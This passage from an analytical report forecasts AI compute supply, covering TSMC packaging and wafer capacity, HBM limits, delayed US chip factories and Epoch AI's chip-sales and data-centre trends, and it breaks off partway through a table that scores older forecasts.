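| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $32.2–33.4 billion | $33.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $34.6–35.8 billion | $35.9 billion |
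| Second quarter of 2026 | $39.0–40.2 billion | $40.2 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $44.6–45.8 billion | $46.7 billion |

All four results were at or above the top of the range. The annual forecast moved further, from 30% growth to 44%, which makes 2026 revenue about 11% higher than TSMC's January guidance implied. In 2025 the company expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by around 45% a year, and in January 2026 it raised this long-term forecast to between 55% and 60% a year for the five years from 2024. Over five years, growth of 45% a year multiplies revenue by 6.4, while growth of 57%, near the middle of the new range, multiplies it by 9.5. In July Wei said growth was now stronger than the January forecast but gave no figure.

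Companies often give guidance they expect to beat, which may explain the quarterly results. But a foundry also has a reason to build less capacity than it expects customers to want. The newsvendor model, a standard model in operations research, describes the choice with a rule. The company should build until

probability that demand fits within capacity = cost of a missed sale ÷ (cost of a missed sale + cost of idle capacity)

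If a unit of idle capacity costs TSMC three times as much as a missed sale, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. TSMC should then choose a capacity that it thinks demand has a 75% chance of exceeding. A forecaster who treated that capacity as the company's best guess of demand would usually underestimate demand.

The ratio of three is only an illustration, but TSMC probably loses little when it runs short. Wei says adopting a foundry's technology and bringing a product to high volume takes about five years, so most customers wait instead of leaving. An empty factory, however, keeps losing value. Wei told analysts he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. If customers could switch easily, the rule would favour building more, because TSMC makes about 66 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales.

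TSMC may be becoming less cautious. It doesn't normally add capacity to a chip generation once it has reached its target, but in April it announced three new 3 nm factories, and in October it added another in Taiwan. Wei also said in October that the company did not intend to leave business to others. Competition may be one reason, since Intel has raised its own 2026 spending from $18 billion to $20 billion (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*). It is therefore risky to assume that TSMC's output will exceed its plans by as much in 2028 as it did in 2026.

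### From packaged wafers to H100-equivalents

A wafer count becomes a compute forecast in three steps:

H100-equivalents a year = wafers a month × 12 × good accelerators per wafer × H100-equivalents per accelerator

At 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC would process 1.56 million wafers in a year.

We can estimate the number of accelerators per wafer from the DIGITIMES forecast for 2027. If TSMC packages 85.8% of 26 million accelerators, it packages 22.3 million. If its capacity grows steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the start of the year to 200,000 at the end, it averages 165,000 a month, or 1.98 million for the year. Dividing the first total by the second gives 11.3 accelerators per wafer, which allows for faulty packages and for wafers that TSMC uses for other products. If capacity reached 250,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, the figure would be 9.8.

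A second method starts from the size of the package, which chipmakers measure in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC's largest packages in mass production cover 5.5 reticles, or about 4,700 square millimetres, and a 300-millimetre wafer covers about 70,700 square millimetres. The Taiwanese commentary *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026) estimates that packages use only about 45% of the wafer, because large rectangles fit badly into a circle. TSMC says that 98% of the packages work.

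70,700 × 0.45 ÷ 4,700 × 0.98 ≈ 6.6 accelerators per wafer

The 45% figure is rough. Nine square packages of this size would just fit on a wafer in a three-by-three grid. The first method gives a higher number mainly because many accelerators are smaller than 5.5 reticles.

The last and least certain input is the computing power of each accelerator. Each Nvidia Blackwell GPU at Abilene provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Wei said performance has doubled or tripled with each recent Nvidia generation, so the table assumes 5 H100-equivalents for each of the largest packages. In that case, it also assumes that other products take 10% of the wafers.

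| | Mixed sizes, average equal to Blackwell | Mixed sizes, average half of Blackwell | Largest packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 1.56 million | 1.56 million | 1.56 million |
| Share used for accelerators | Included in next row | Included in next row | 90% |
| Good accelerators per wafer | 11.3 | 11.3 | 6.6 |
| Accelerators a year | 17.6 million | 17.6 million | 9.3 million |
| H100-equivalents each | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
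| H100-equivalents a year | 44 million | 22 million | 46 million |

Larger packages take up more of the wafer but also provide more compute, so compute per wafer varies less than accelerators per wafer. This is part of why the totals in the first and last columns are close, though luck also contributed.

The memory shortage is a reason to take the middle column seriously. Current HBM production can support 34 to 40 GW of new facility power a year. Divided among 26 million accelerators, that is 1.3 to 1.5 kW each, about half of what a Blackwell needs at Abilene. Either many of the 26 million are much smaller chips, or there won't be enough memory to make them all. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the average accelerator probably does more than half the work of a Blackwell, and the total is probably between 22 and 44 million.

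On these assumptions, the gap between 88,000 and 130,000 wafers a month equals 7 to 14 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with about 20 million for all AI chips sold as of 2025. A wrong estimate of TSMC's packaging capacity can therefore distort a forecast of world compute more than a long delay at any single campus.

The calculation also assumes that TSMC runs at 130,000 for a full year. If it rose from 75,000 to 130,000 during 2026, it averaged about 102,500, or a fifth fewer wafers. Processors for ordinary servers will also take a growing share, because AI agents need more of them. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects this to increase AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027.

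The wafer count will become harder to interpret from 2028. TSMC plans 14-reticle packages for that year, with two and a half times the area of today's largest package. It is also developing rectangular panels to replace round wafers, and 黃 expects the panels to raise the usable share of the area to over 80%.

### Packaging, wafers and memory as the limit

Packaging ran short first. TrendForce (2026) dates the CoWoS shortage to 2023. By April 2026, as AI chips moved from 4 nm to 3 nm, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described 3 nm capacity as even more constrained than before. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both packaging and 3 nm capacity.

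| Date | Source | What was short |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | TrendForce | Packaging |
| Second half of 2025 | Spencer and Singh | HBM, in addition to packaging |
| January 2026 | TSMC | Wafers |
| April 2026 | TrendForce | 3 nm and 2 nm wafers, and packaging |
| July 2026 | TSMC | Packaging |
| September 2026 | Chen | 3 nm and 2 nm wafers, and packaging |

These accounts are compatible, because Nvidia may have enough memory and lack packaging while a smaller designer has the reverse problem.

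Prices are a poor way to tell which shortage is worst, because TSMC deliberately holds its prices down. Wei said that TSMC's customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase. Memory therefore looks far scarcer when judged by price. Memory prices rose about tenfold in little over a year, while IDC reports that TSMC raised wafer prices by just over 5%. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported that the company might raise packaging prices by up to 20%.

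The packaging shortage may be the first to ease. The investors cited by TrendForce in June expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow from around 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. They also expected other packaging companies to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, which would not appear in a count of TSMC's capacity alone. Wei welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology, since TSMC can sell more wafers if someone else packages them.

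HBM therefore deserves at least as much attention as CoWoS in forecasts for 2027. The two are also linked, because TSMC makes the bottom layer of some HBM stacks on its 3 nm lines.

### Earlier signals from memory makers and ASML

Memory makers' plans can give more warning than packaging orders. A new memory factory takes about two years to build, so one that breaks ground in December 2026 will add little HBM before the end of 2028. Memory makers can add HBM sooner by converting existing lines from ordinary memory. According to a January 2026 article reposted on Longport, they are doing this, and it is raising consumer electronics prices. Announced conversions therefore help forecast HBM supply over the next year or so, while new factories affect the forecast for 2028 or later.

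Growth in HBM output doesn't necessarily bring a matching increase in accelerators, however, because each package is using more of it. 黃 reports that the number of HBM stacks in a package has risen from four to as many as twelve. TSMC's planned 14-reticle package would hold 20. If every accelerator went from 12 stacks to 20, memory makers would have to produce two-thirds more stacks to supply the same number of accelerators.

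The Dutch company ASML gives an even earlier signal. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In July 2026, the day before TSMC's results call, it announced that it would expand its EUV production capacity for 2028. Foundries have to install and test the machines before using them, so those built in 2028 will mostly affect chip supply from about 2029. Epoch AI's list of data centres does not extend that far.

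ASML's orders are also a vague signal of AI chip supply, because TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers all buy EUV machines and use them for phone and computer chips as well as AI chips. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked TSMC whether its competitors might take more of the extra machines. If they did, ASML's orders would rise without any increase in TSMC's future output. Orders for High-NA, ASML's newest type of machine, will be even less useful for predicting TSMC's AI chip output this decade, because TSMC doesn't plan to start using it until 2030.

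### Double ordering and TSMC's checks

During a shortage, customers have a reason to ask for more than they need, because they expect to receive only part of what they request. Several chip designers may also plan for the same sale. If a cloud company wants 1 million accelerators and two designers each expect to win 700,000 of them, TSMC receives forecasts for 1.4 million. The same thing happens in the Texas grid queue.

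Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives tend to be aggressive about their own prospects. TSMC therefore compares its customers' forecasts with its own estimate of the whole market. It also asks the cloud companies, which are its customers' customers, about their plans and finances, and checks the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage.

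The evidence behind these checks has improved. In January Wei relied partly on cloud companies, which told him that they had arranged their power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the real bottleneck. Cloud companies want TSMC to build more factories, so they had a reason to say this. Three months earlier, Satya Nadella had said that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. By October, according to 张, TSMC was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centres. The company said the feedback was good but did not name the sites.

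Because of these checks, TSMC's plans and data-centre announcements are not independent forecasts. If TSMC expands because it sees many data centres under construction, and developers build because they expect TSMC to supply the chips, both forecasts can be too high even when they agree.

If the packaging gap is 10% at the end of 2026 and a tenth of demand is duplicate orders, there is no real shortage. Raising prices would do little to expose the duplicates, since customers pay the higher price only on what they finally buy. A deposit that they lose if they cancel would work better, as the minimum bill did in Ohio.

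Double ordering has little effect on chip supply while the shortage lasts, because TSMC sells everything it can make and the duplicate orders only lengthen the queue. It becomes a risk when the factories in the 2026 budget open in 2028 and 2029. Customers who then receive all the chips they need can cancel their duplicate orders, which would leave TSMC with idle capacity just when forecasts based on its spending predicted the fastest growth.

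## Announced chip factories in the United States

TSMC is spending part of its record budget on factories in the United States, where Intel and Samsung are also building. New factories get more publicity than the conversions of existing lines that supplied much of TSMC's extra output in 2026, but their announced production dates have been less reliable. The table lists four factories for advanced chips. Their owners originally promised production at all four by the end of 2026 at the latest, but only one was in volume production in early December.

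| Factory | Announced | First date for production | Latest date | Slippage | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | May 2020 | 2024 | Late 2024 (met) | None | In volume production |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | Second half of 2024 | Early 2027 | 2 to 3 years | Trial stage |
| Intel Ohio, first | January 2022 | 2025 | 2030–31 | 5 to 6 years | Steel frame going up |
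| TSMC Arizona, second | December 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | About 1 year | Built, tools going in |

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's original press release, reproduced in iClarified's *TSMC Officially Announces Plan to Build $12 Billion Plant* (2020), described a factory that would make 20,000 wafers of 5 nm chips a month. Construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking equipment. Blackridge Research's *TSMC to Invest $65 Billion for the Development of Semiconductor Factories* (2024) still gave the first half of 2025 as the start date. But according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Significantly Higher Capex Over Next 3 Years* (2026), volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, as originally planned.

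Output then took time to build up. TrendForce reported that in May 2026 TSMC expected Arizona to produce 1.8 times as much that year as in 2025, with a similar share of working chips to its Taiwanese factories. Even if the factory runs at full capacity in 2026, its 2025 output averaged no more than about 56% of that capacity. A forecaster who assumed full capacity from opening day would have overestimated the first year's output by at least 80%.

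TSMC delayed the opening of its second factory, then brought it forward. It first promised 2026, but in January 2024 it changed the date to 2027 or 2028, partly because it didn't yet know how much the American government would contribute. It later settled on 2028. In January 2026, after record earnings, it moved the opening up to 2027, according to *TSMC speeds up Phoenix chip expansion*. In October it narrowed the date to the third quarter, as 张 reports.

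TSMC's promised investment in Arizona has grown 22-fold, from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion in October 2026. Planned output has grown less, because factories have become more expensive. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 2 nm factory module producing about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. At that price, $265 billion would pay for eight to eleven modules of the size TSMC announced in 2020, and fewer if some of the money goes to packaging and research.

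### Intel in Ohio

Intel broke ground near New Albany, Ohio, eight months after announcing the project in January 2022. It planned to open the first of two factories in 2025 but later moved the date to 2027, according to ENR. In February 2025 Intel postponed it again, planning to finish the first building in 2030 and start operations in 2030 or 2031, with the second factory following in 2032 (*Ohio One Construction Timeline Update*, 2025).

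Intel said it made the change to match production to demand. Fortune (2025) also cited financial concerns and the departure of the chief executive, Pat Gelsinger. WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) reports that his successor, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed construction further and said the company had invested too much too soon. Analyst John Vinh told the station that Intel had been less disciplined under Gelsinger about adding capacity without customer commitments.

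Intel has more money to spend, but the schedule for its Ohio site hasn't changed. In July, it raised its 2026 capital expenditure and said 2027's would be significantly higher, which van Gerven thinks could mean it is winning outside customers. Intel still expected in August to complete the first Ohio factory by 2031. In October, EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026) reported that workers had installed a major steel truss, with no change to the dates.

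Most of the spending at the site is also still to come. Intel had spent $3.7 billion by the end of 2024, according to ENR, and just over $5 billion a year later, which implies about $1.3 billion in 2025. The two factories are supposed to cost $28 billion. To spend the remaining $23 billion by the end of 2030, Intel would need to average $4.6 billion a year, about three and a half times its 2025 rate. Spending normally rises late in a project because chipmakers buy most of their equipment then. But Tim Bubb, a county commissioner, told WYSU that as far as he knew, Intel had not yet ordered the machines, which take about two years to arrive.

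Some of Intel's money is probably going to Fab 62, a factory in Arizona, so a rise in a company's total budget is weak evidence that it will speed up a particular factory. Intel began installing tools at Fab 62 in October 2026 and expects mass production there by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Intel's cuts were also badly timed. It cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to James (2026) in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*.

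### Samsung in Taylor and the value of a customer

Samsung promised in 2021 that its $17 billion factory in Taylor would be running in the second half of 2024. It put up the building but struggled to find large customers. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, and progress resumed. In April 2026 Samsung held a ceremony for the arrival of the factory's equipment. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung had finished its version of the AI5 by July.

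Reports differ on when trial production starts at Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas. 金融界's *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026) said in September that trial production of Tesla's AI5 chip had already begun, ahead of a planned start around November. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) gives December. The September report may describe test wafers on a single line, and the Free Press Journal report a trial of the whole factory. Both report that the factory is due to supply Tesla from 2027, and EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026) gives early 2027 for full-scale production. Not all of the output will add to data-centre compute, because Tesla also wants AI5 chips for cars and robots.

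The lack of a committed customer explains the longest delays better than labour or permits do. TSMC announced a delay of about a year because skilled workers were scarce, but it mostly avoided that delay. TSMC also needed permits for its fourth Arizona factory and its first packaging plant there, but neither Intel nor Samsung blamed permits for their multi-year delays.

Texas Instruments is a useful comparison because it designs and sells its own chips, so it doesn't need to persuade other companies to use its factories. An earlier version of Texas Instruments' *Sherman, Texas* said production would start "as early as 2025", and the company had started production there by December 2025. The factory makes analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and temperature and need less advanced equipment. It adds nothing to AI compute, but it shows that an American factory can open on time.

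### Construction times in the United States and Taiwan

In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. American factories took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production, and Taiwanese ones 654 days. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s. VerWey argued that environmental permits contributed to the delays.

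An 82-day difference between the two averages cannot explain a delay like Intel's. The averages also cover only completed factories, so they don't show what share of announced factories ever opens.

TSMC's recent plans suggest a wider gap for the newest factories. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months later. In November it applied for local tax breaks for a $22.6 billion factory in Brazos County, Texas, where production would start in 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). The comparison exaggerates the effect of location, because TSMC already has a large base in Tainan and is still evaluating Texas. It may also want the Texas capacity later than the Tainan capacity.

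### Finished buildings and installed tools

A chip factory's building is called a shell until the owner installs equipment. Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the $22.6 billion in TSMC's Texas application, or 62%, and TSMC has budgeted most of that $14 billion for 2030. Chipmakers can therefore finish a shell for a fraction of the total cost and wait for customers before buying the equipment.

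TSMC had finished the shell of its second Arizona factory by January 2026 and planned to move in tools from the second half of the year. Volume production would start about 18 to 20 months after the shell was finished and about a year after the first tools arrived. The building for Intel's Fab 62 was also finished before its tools arrived, and Intel expects mass production there about two years after the first tools arrive. A completed roof in satellite images is therefore a much earlier signal for a chip factory than for a data centre, which usually opens about five months after its roof is finished.

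### Subsidies as a reason to announce

Governments give companies reasons to announce factories early and describe them optimistically. Intel announced its Ohio project six months before Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, and warned that the project's pace would depend on the subsidies. TSMC also mentioned federal and state support in its 2020 announcement, and later qualified for up to $6.6 billion under the act. Some of its more recent expansion in Arizona was part of a broader agreement between the United States and Taiwan. TSMC says that major American customers have also been asking for more capacity in the country.

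The federal grants were useful to forecasters because companies received the money in stages, as they reached construction and production milestones. That changed for Intel in August 2025, when the government agreed to release the rest of its grants in return for about 10% of the company, as TrendForce reports. The new terms also dropped the milestones, so Intel's receipt of the money is no longer evidence of progress in Ohio.

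Applications for state and local support are even weaker evidence. The Texas Enterprise Fund pays only for projects that might otherwise go to another state, so a company has to apply before it has committed to Texas. Applicants can also list later phases that they may never build, and officials like to announce large investments and job totals.

### Terafab at its earliest stage

Terafab is a plan by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX to make their own chips for AI, cars and robots. At its launch in March 2026, Musk described a single site that would make and package 2 nm processors and memory, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Output would start at 100,000 wafers a month and grow to 1 million. Musk gave no date for first production, according to Bits&Chips.

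The investment figures that followed cover different parts of the project. The May figures come from an application for a property tax reduction in Grimes County, reported in *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas* (Tom's Hardware). The August figure comes from *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). The last column shows the monthly wafer capacity each sum would buy if SpaceX spent all of it on capacity for 2 nm processors, at $25 billion to $35 billion per 20,000 wafers a month.

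| Date | Investment | What it covers | Wafers a month it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $55 billion | Initial phases | 31,000–44,000 |
| May 2026 | Up to $119 billion | All phases | 68,000–95,000 |
| August 2026 | Over $16.8 billion | First phase | 10,000–13,000 |

Even the largest sum would not pay for the 100,000 wafers a month that Musk gave as a starting point, and spending on the first phase would pay for only about a tenth of that capacity. Musk's eventual aim is to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt (1,000 GW) of power. Bernstein analysts estimated that this would cost $5 trillion to $13 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Factory to Rule Them All* (2026).

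*Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that construction of a smaller part of the project began at Tesla's Austin campus in April, and that the main production site will be in Grimes County. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) describes September photographs of concrete foundations and a growing area of cleared land.

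There is much less evidence of firm orders. 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that Terafab's purchasing managers visited equipment makers in Japan in November to discuss delivery dates. They had told suppliers informally that the project aimed for 1 million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 of them for memory. The article calls this a long-term vision, not orders. Zhang's *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (2026) cites a SpaceX filing showing that SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and still had to negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending.

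In October Musk set a target of volume production in 2028, which he called "very aggressive", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). He expected volume production in the second half of that year and said ASML and other suppliers would speed up deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*.

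The target leaves almost no room for delay. Jon Peddie Research estimates that equipment takes 18 months or more to arrive. If SpaceX ordered everything in December 2026, the tools would arrive around June 2028. TSMC expects to need a year between first tools and volume production in Arizona, and on that schedule SpaceX would reach volume production in mid-2029. Faster deliveries could bring that date forward, but SpaceX and Tesla have never run an advanced chip factory. Even Samsung, an experienced chipmaker, may not start production at its planned second factory in Taylor until 2030.

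Experienced partners would make Terafab more credible. Intel joined in April and is supposed to contribute expertise in design, manufacturing and packaging. On 7 October, Musk said that his own companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC might sublease part of it. On 15 October, TSMC's C.C. Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. He said different arrangements were possible, "but the fab has to be run by TSMC". The two positions are compatible if TSMC runs only the part it leases, but neither side has announced a deal.

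A deal might increase the world's supply of chips by less than the full output of the leased space. TSMC might use Terafab instead of building its own factory in Texas, and it would need engineers and machines that it could have used elsewhere. Faster deliveries from ASML to Terafab might also add less than Terafab's full output, because another chipmaker would get its machines later if ASML could not make more in time.

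### Signals to watch before first production

The most useful early signal is a signed customer contract with a stated purchase. Samsung signed one with Tesla about 18 months before the date now planned for full production at its Taylor factory. A similar contract for Intel's Ohio factories would be stronger evidence than another increase in their total budget. Tesla and SpaceX are their own customers at Terafab, so the equivalent evidence there would be a binding spending commitment.

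Tool deliveries come next, roughly one to two years before volume production at the second TSMC factory and at Fab 62. They are also harder to reverse, since the tools cost more than the building. First wafers come only a few months before volume production, and engineers may use them to test a process that doesn't yet produce enough working chips to sell. An observer should therefore distinguish trial wafers from volume production, especially when a company holds a ceremony for the first wafers.

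New factories can add little to AI compute before the end of 2028. Even if TSMC's second Arizona factory meets its target date of the third quarter of 2027, few of its chips are likely to be running in data centres before 2028. Packaging and memory may also remain scarcer than wafers. Existing factories can add capacity much faster. TSMC's 3 nm capacity grew by 30,000 to 45,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026, one and a half to two times the planned output of its first Arizona factory.

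The effect could be large later on. Suppose that a factory makes 20,000 wafers a month, all for AI, that 60 large processors fit on each wafer and two-thirds of them work. With two processors in each accelerator, as in Nvidia's Blackwell, the factory could supply 4.8 million accelerators a year:

20,000 × 12 × 60 × 2/3 ÷ 2 = 4.8 million

At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that comes to 12 million H100-equivalents a year, more than half of all the AI compute sold as of 2025. Phone and computer chips would take some of the wafers. But whether Intel fully equips its Ohio factory could matter more for forecasts of 2030 than what happens to any single data centre.

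## Forecasts of total AI compute, checked against chip sales and running sites

Any forecast of total AI compute depends heavily on its assumed growth rate. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, and found that they had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total.

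The 3.3-fold rate is out of date because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. Sales may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and that the market may be between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

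The assumed growth rate makes a large difference within two years. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists sales by manufacturer for the last quarter of 2025, totalling 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers would sell about 33 million during 2026, bringing the cumulative total to 53 million by the end of 2026 and 136 million by the end of 2027. At 3.3-fold, the total at the end of 2027 would be about 194 million, or 40% more. The latest data support the lower rate. That rate implies that the total grew 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold growth over one year.

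### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI hardware every quarter but rarely the number of chips. Epoch AI uses the company's remarks to investors to split the revenue between chip models, then divides by an estimated price:

chips sold = revenue from a model ÷ average price

For the third quarter of 2025, for example, it assigned $23.3 billion to the B300, a version of Blackwell. At $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

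Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its total is about 7% too low in H100-equivalents, because a Blackwell counts for more than a Hopper and the overestimate of Hoppers only partly offsets the underestimate of Blackwells.

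The estimates for other companies are weaker. For Google's TPUs (its own AI chips), Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their manufacture. For Amazon, it relies on one company disclosure and evidence from data centres, and for Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

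Data for the most recent quarter can be very incomplete. Epoch AI's January 2026 data contained only about 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, a third of the later figure, mainly because Nvidia's published accounts only went up to October. Taken at face value, that number implied that sales had fallen by more than half. For the same reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of just over 15 million in January, while the estimate for the end of 2025 is now about 20 million.

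The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that AI chips equivalent to 15 million H100s needed over 10 GW of power. That figure probably covers the chips alone, because in its sales data Epoch AI calculates power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum rated power. A whole data centre needs roughly twice as much.

Old totals also circulate for months. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a July New York Times article that gives the number of AI chips in data centres "today" as about 20 million. That figure may be a count of individual chips. If it is in H100-equivalents, it was about half a year out of date, and chipmakers had sold roughly 33 million H100-equivalents by July.

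### Sold chips and running chips

Epoch AI counts a chip once it is delivered, even if the chip is still waiting for a building with power. Assuming a wait of one quarter, Epoch AI estimated that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025.

The wait between a chip's sale and its use matters because sales grow so quickly. At 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of all the compute ever sold was sold in the last three months. If the average wait rose from one quarter to two, the total running at the end of 2025 would be about 12 million instead of 16 million. Running compute grows as fast as sales if the wait stays constant, but more slowly while the wait is lengthening. That could happen if more buyers had chips they couldn't plug in, as Microsoft did in 2025.

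### Record sites and compute per watt

The largest single sites have grown faster than recent chip sales. Since August 2024, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives ten months for the record in IT power. A doubling time converts to annual growth as follows:

annual growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Seven months is equivalent to 3.3-fold growth a year and ten months to 2.3-fold. If compute grows 3.3-fold while power grows 2.3-fold, compute per watt must grow about 1.4-fold:

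3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4

The 1.4 figure is uncertain because each trend depends on only a few record holders. When Epoch AI added realistic errors to its compute data and refitted the trend 1,000 times, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year. Dividing these by the same growth in power would give anything from no gain in compute per watt to more than a doubling each year.

Chip specifications suggest a slower gain in energy efficiency. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. A B300, which went on sale almost three years later, is rated at 1,400 watts but is 2.5 times as fast, so it needs about 550 watts per H100-equivalent, an improvement of only about 9% a year. For the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, the improvement is about 20% a year. Google's TPU v7 needs only about 410 watts per H100-equivalent, so some of the gain at record sites may come from differences between manufacturers.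 *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement of 34% a year for leading systems between 2019 and early 2025, but it uses a different number format, which may favour newer chips more or less. Forecasts for sites such as Shackelford County depend directly on the rate of improvement.

### The lull in record sites

In June 2026 Epoch AI forecast that no site would have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The table extends the trend Epoch AI had fitted to earlier record-holding sites and compares it with the compute of the largest site at each date.

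| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 0.10 million | 0.10 million |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 0.47 million | 0.48 million |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 0.69 million | 0.64 million |
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 million | 1.48 million |
| October 2027 | Colossus 2, if nothing changes | 1.48 million | 3.9 million |

The forecast has been right so far. Colossus 2 jumped ahead of the trend in mid-2026, and the trend has only just caught up, so the lull will start to show in 2027. New Carlisle has overtaken Colossus 2 in IT power, but only by about 10% (1,037 MW against 946 MW in Epoch AI's November ranking).

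Epoch AI also expected record sites to return to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028, which now looks less likely. That forecast relied on a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI has since moved Hyperion's projected start to the end of 2028. Even if Cedar Rapids opens on time, it will be about a fifth below the trend. Colossus 2 could also break its own record in 2027, when Epoch AI projects it will reach 1,531 MW of IT power. With the same chips as today, that would be about 2.4 million H100-equivalents.

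Total compute can keep growing even when no new site sets a size record. If chip sales have followed the trend, 42 million H100-equivalents would be running worldwide in December 2026, and Colossus 2 has only about 3.5% of them. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom shipped more compute in those three months than Colossus 2 contains.

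### Four older forecasts

Enough time has passed to score four older forecasts, at least in part. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the paper by Pilz and colleagues predicted the size of the largest cluster. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated how far power and chip supply would allow training to grow. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) covered total AI compute worldwide.

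The figures for Pilz and colleagues and for *AI 2027* in the table apply the growth rates in each forecast to December 2026.

| Forecast | Main inputs | Forecast for 2026 | Latest estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Past growth of training compute | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | 1.5 million, 1.3 GW | Too low by a quarter to a third |
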